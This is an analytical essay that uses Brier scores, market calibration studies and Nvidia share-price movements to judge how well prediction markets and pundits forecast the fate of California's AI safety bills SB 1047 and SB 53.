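The Brier score is a common way to grade a probability. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. SB 1047 did not become law, so the outcome is 0, and each score is the square of the chance the forecaster gave the bill. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a certain but wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

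| Forecast | Date | Chance of becoming law | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% base rate of vetoes | Probably before 17 September | 85% | 0.85² = 0.72 |
| Polymarket before Newsom's remark | 17 September | 46% | 0.46² = 0.21 |
| Trader who gave a veto 60% | Probably before 17 September | 40% | 0.40² = 0.16 |
| Trader who gave a veto 80% | Probably before 17 September | 20% | 0.20² = 0.04 |
| Polymarket after Newsom's remark | 17 September | 20% | 0.20² = 0.04 |
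| Mowshowitz's Manifold market | 20 September | 26% | 0.26² = 0.07 |

The base rate did much worse than a coin flip. Even the better figure, the 18% rate for late bills, would have scored 0.67.

Both forecasts scored 0.04, but the trader's is more impressive. That trader probably put a veto at 80% before Newsom talked about a "chilling effect", while Polymarket's traders did so only after hearing him. Later forecasts have an advantage because more information is available. In *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets*, Mancino, Sevim and colleagues (2026) sorted 679 large Polymarket markets into four groups. In every group, the average gap between price and outcome was smaller one day before the end than seven days before.

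A fair comparison needs forecasts of the same event made at the same time. The closest example here is Polymarket's 46% against the forecasts of the two individual traders, both of which were more accurate. But the forum post's question went to the people with the largest No positions on Manifold, so their forecasts were bound to look good if Newsom didn't sign and bad if he did.

### What one veto can show

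A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and those given a 60% chance about 60% of the time. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts. On a single bill, the best score always goes to whoever gave the actual outcome the highest probability. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so someone who had called a signature impossible would have scored a perfect 0.

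Suppose 46% was the right probability before Newsom's remark. A forecaster who said 20% would still have had a 54% chance of scoring better than one who said 46%, because she would score better if Newsom vetoed the bill. Over many such bills her average score would be worse, at 0.32 against 0.25, but the result of a single bill wouldn't show that.

The veto is very weak evidence for the trader's 80% estimate over Polymarket's earlier price of 54%. A veto was about 1.5 times as likely (0.80 / 0.54) if the trader was right. Starting from even odds, eight similar bills would all have to be vetoed before the odds in the trader's favour reached 20 to 1. The veto is stronger evidence against the base rate, since it was more than five times as likely on the trader's estimate as on a 15% one.

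### Was the veto obvious?

Dean Ball thought the veto was obvious after Newsom's remark, and he called the prediction markets "low-iq throughout". Mowshowitz answered anyone who found the veto obvious with his "Free Money" question of why nobody had taken the profit.

Buying $1,000 of No shares at 80 cents would have paid $1,250 after 13 days, a 25% gain. Struct lists no fees.

Betting on a veto was free money only for someone who was nearly certain of one. A trader who put the chance of a veto at 80% expected to break even. At 90% she expected a return of 12.5%, and at 95% about 19%, with a one-in-twenty chance of losing her whole stake. The bet should have appealed to anyone who found the veto obvious.

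Ball didn't need to be well calibrated to profit. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) proves that a forecaster can have a worse Brier score and still earn more, because profit depends only on being on the right side of the price. If the true chance of the bill becoming law after the remark was 15%, someone who put it at 1% would have been further from the truth than the market at 20%, and would score worse over many such bills. But they would have bought No at 80 cents when it was worth 85, for an expected profit of 5 cents a share.

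The size of the market limited what anyone could win. The average transaction was about $165. Struct's volume figure of $554,000 covers the market's whole life, including trades after the veto, and even that may be too high. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) found that only about 45% of Polymarket's headline volume in 2024 was real trading, after removing records from addresses that only relayed trades. If Struct's figure has the same problem, the real total was about $250,000.

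A large bet would also have pushed up its own price. If someone had spent $10,000 on No shares at an average of 88 cents (an invented figure, because no record of the offers on the market has been found), the profit would have been about $1,360. That's a decent reward, but not enough to draw professional investors away from other work.

Polymarket also barred Americans from trading. The CFTC (2022), the federal agency that regulates derivatives, had fined it $1.4 million for running an unregistered market. The settlement required Polymarket to block US users, according to The Block's *Following CFTC settlement, prediction platform Polymarket geoblocks trades in the US* (2022), but the reporter got around the restriction with a VPN, software that hides a user's location. Fortune (2024) reported on 9 September, the day SB 1047 reached Newsom, that Polymarket had not signalled whether it would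 reopen to Americans. An unknown number of Americans traded anyway, according to Axios' *Polymarket to return to U.S. after acquisition* (2025).

The people best placed to predict Newsom's decision were lobbyists, legislative staff and policy writers in the United States. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) points out that mispricing gets corrected only when informed traders are willing to trade, and many of these people could not trade without breaking the rules. They could use Manifold, where No at 74 offered a 35% return, but mostly in play money.

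The answer to Mowshowitz's question is that many of those who might have known couldn't easily bet, and those who could bet stood to make little. But correcting the price in a small market also takes little money. If the veto really was obvious to everyone paying attention, a few dozen people outside the United States with a few hundred dollars each could probably have pushed the price of No well above 80 cents. The price stayed short of certainty, which suggests that many attentive people had doubts. Ball also gave no probability that could be scored.

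### Do thin markets forecast badly?

Ball's guess that there was too little trading is plausible, but studies of Polymarket disagree about whether thin trading makes prices less accurate. Mancino and colleagues ranked markets by volume, number of transactions and number of traders. A week before the markets ended, the price was more than 25 points from the outcome in 145 of the 508 less active markets (29%), compared with 19 of the 171 most active ones (11%).

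A large gap between price and outcome does not always mean the price was wrong. If an event has a 40% chance and the price is 40 cents, the price is exactly right but will still be at least 40 points away from the outcome. The less-watched markets may have had larger gaps because their events were less predictable. They were also not very thin, since the study covered only Polymarket's 1,000 largest markets. They averaged nearly $6 million in volume, about ten times as much as the SB 1047 market.

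*Polymarket-v1 Database* reports contrary evidence. Across 1,019 markets, the number of trades had no detectable relationship with the Brier score. Markets with a wide spread, or gap between what buyers offer and what sellers ask, had better scores, although a wide spread is normally a sign of a poor market. The paper's explanation is that high trading costs keep casual bettors out and leave niche questions to specialists. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the markets with wide spreads had easier questions.

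Rasooly and Rozzi got around this problem with an experiment on 817 Manifold markets. They chose at random whether to push each market's price up by five points, push it down or leave it alone, so the difficulty of the questions could not explain the results. Other traders undid part of each push, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. It lasted longer in markets with fewer traders. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 only 12 days after his remark, so a price that was a few points off could easily have stayed off until the veto.

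An error of a few percentage points wouldn't make Ball right, however. If "obvious" means at most a 5% chance of the bill becoming law, he was right only if Polymarket's estimate was at least 15 points too high. Thin trading also doesn't explain why the estimate would be too high rather than too low.

A better argument for Ball comes from the long-run record of political markets. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, examined 353 million trades on Polymarket and Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, and found that political prices sat too close to 50% on both. Le fitted the following relationship, where the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds:

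log-odds of the event = *a* + *b* × log-odds implied by the price

If prices are well calibrated, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. For politics on Polymarket, *b* averaged 1.45, so unlikely events happened less often than their prices implied. With *a* set to 0, a price of 20 cents corresponds to a probability of about 12%, and 46 cents to about 44%.

If SB 1047 was a typical political market, Polymarket's price was about right before Newsom's remark and about eight points too high afterwards. It may not have been typical, since Le's political category also includes elections, and a single correction for the whole category is crude. Still, the estimate is a reason to think traders underreacted to the remark. It supports a milder version of Ball's complaint, in which a veto was more likely than the price implied but there was still roughly one chance in eight that Ball would be wrong.

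Polymarket's general reputation for accuracy is also open to question. DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* reports that Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University studied about 2,500 markets and found Polymarket the least accurate of the platforms they compared.

### What share prices showed about the bill

Mowshowitz also used the odds to test a claim about the bill. Opponents had said SB 1047 would badly damage the AI industry. If investors believed that, he reasoned, technology shares should have risen when the bill's chances fell. He thought Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use, was the best stock to watch, because any large drop in AI development would hurt it, while Google and Microsoft might gain from a law that also burdened their competitors.

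The veto came on a Sunday, when the stock market was closed, so nobody could watch prices react minute by minute. Mowshowitz looked instead at 17 September, when Polymarket's odds fell by 26 points, and Monday 30 September, the first trading day after the veto. He saw no substantial movement in share prices on either day and concluded that the reaction was "incompatible" with the bill having a large effect on the industry. His "Free Money" question also came from this comparison. He argued that the betting odds showed investors had not already known the veto was coming, which could otherwise have explained why shares didn't move on the 30th.

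He was right that nothing dramatic happened. On 17 September the Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies, rose 0.2%, according to WTOP (2024). Nvidia fell about 1%, from $116.78 (Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update*, 2024) to $115.59 (Webull's *NASDAQ NVDA*). If the bill was bad for Nvidia, its shares should have risen. On 30 September the Nasdaq rose 0.4%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wall Street sets more records to close a winning September* (2024).

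The test could have detected only an enormous effect. The bill's chances fell by 26 points on 17 September, so Nvidia's shares should have moved by only 26% of the bill's full effect on their value. If the law would have cost Nvidia 10% of its value, the remark should have lifted the shares by 2.6%.

Nvidia often moves that much for no reason related to California. CoinDesk's *Nvidia Becoming More Volatile Than Bitcoin and Ether* (2024) reported that the stock's implied volatility, the size of future price swings implied by option prices, had risen that July from 48% to 71% a year. Dividing these figures by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year, gives a typical daily swing of 3.0% to 4.5%. The stock was no less volatile in September, when it rose 8% on the 11th, according to NBC New York, and 4% on the 19th, according to NBC Boston's *Tesla, Nvidia lead tech-heavy Nasdaq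 to one of best days of 2024* (2024).

A move has to be about twice the typical swing before it stands out, which means at least 6% here.

| Share of Nvidia's value the law would have destroyed | Expected rise on 17 September | Large enough to stand out? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3% | No |
| 10% | 2.6% | No |
| 25% | 6.5% | Barely |
| 50% | 13% | Yes |

Nvidia was worth about $2.8 trillion at the time. A law that cut its value by a tenth would have cost shareholders $280 billion, but Mowshowitz could not have seen that loss on a price chart. Taken at face value, the 1% fall is compatible with the law having any effect on Nvidia's value from a 19% loss to a 27% gain.

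Including 30 September helps only a little. The veto removed at most the last 20 or so points of probability, so the expected movement was even smaller. Even using both days together, the law would have had to reduce Nvidia's value by about 18% for the effect to stand out. Mowshowitz noted that investors' worries about Spruce Pine, a North Carolina town that supplies quartz for making computer chips, could also have hidden a rise caused by the veto on the 30th.

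The timing on the 17th is uncertain too. If Newsom spoke after 1 p.m. in San Francisco, the New York market had already closed, and any reaction would have come on the 18th. Nvidia fell 1.9% that day, but the Federal Reserve also cut interest rates for the first time since 2020, so it's hard to tell whether his remarks had any effect.

The test also assumes that stock investors held the same view as 519 people on Polymarket. If investors already expected a veto, as Ball thought any attentive person should have after the remark, the news on the 30th changed their estimates by much less than 20 points, which makes the test even weaker.

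The share prices are evidence against the most extreme claims. If investors had thought the law would halve the value of the AI industry, Nvidia's shares should have risen by about 13% on 17 September, and they didn't. But share prices can't be used to tell a harmless law from one that would have cost the industry tens of billions of dollars. They also don't measure harm to start-ups, whose shares don't trade on the stock market. Mowshowitz asked what would make a better test. One option would be to compare Nvidia's share price movements with those of similar companies that the bill did not affect, using every day on which the odds moved sharply. This would cancel out some of the noise.

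### The 2025 bill

Forecasters had a second bill to predict in 2025. Early that year, Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* stood at 51%, with only 10 traders. It would resolve to "yes" only if both houses passed, and Newsom signed, a new law mainly about AI safety.

Wiener's new bill, SB 53, was milder than SB 1047. It required the largest developers to publish safety policies and follow them, and it protected whistleblowers. It did not make companies liable for catastrophes, and legislators removed a requirement for outside audits shortly before the final votes. The bill also drew on a report Newsom had commissioned after his veto.

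This time Ball gave a number in advance. In Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published around the start of September 2025, he estimated a roughly 75% chance that SB 53 would become law by the end of that month. On 24 September, on stage with Bill Clinton in New York, Newsom indicated that he would sign it. He did so on the 29th, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Manifold resolved its market as Yes on 4 October.

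On SB 53, Ball's forecast scores 0.06 and Manifold's early price 0.24, but again the comparison is unfair. The Manifold traders were forecasting months earlier, before anyone knew what the bill would look like, while Ball knew that it had passed the Senate and lost its most contested provisions. The base rate did well this time, since a forecaster who assumed a 15% chance of a veto once the bill reached Newsom would have scored 0.02, compared with 0.72 for the same method on SB 1047.

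Ball had also made his question unnecessarily hard. Newsom had until 15 October to decide, so he could have signed the bill too late for the forecast to come true, but he signed it with one day to spare.
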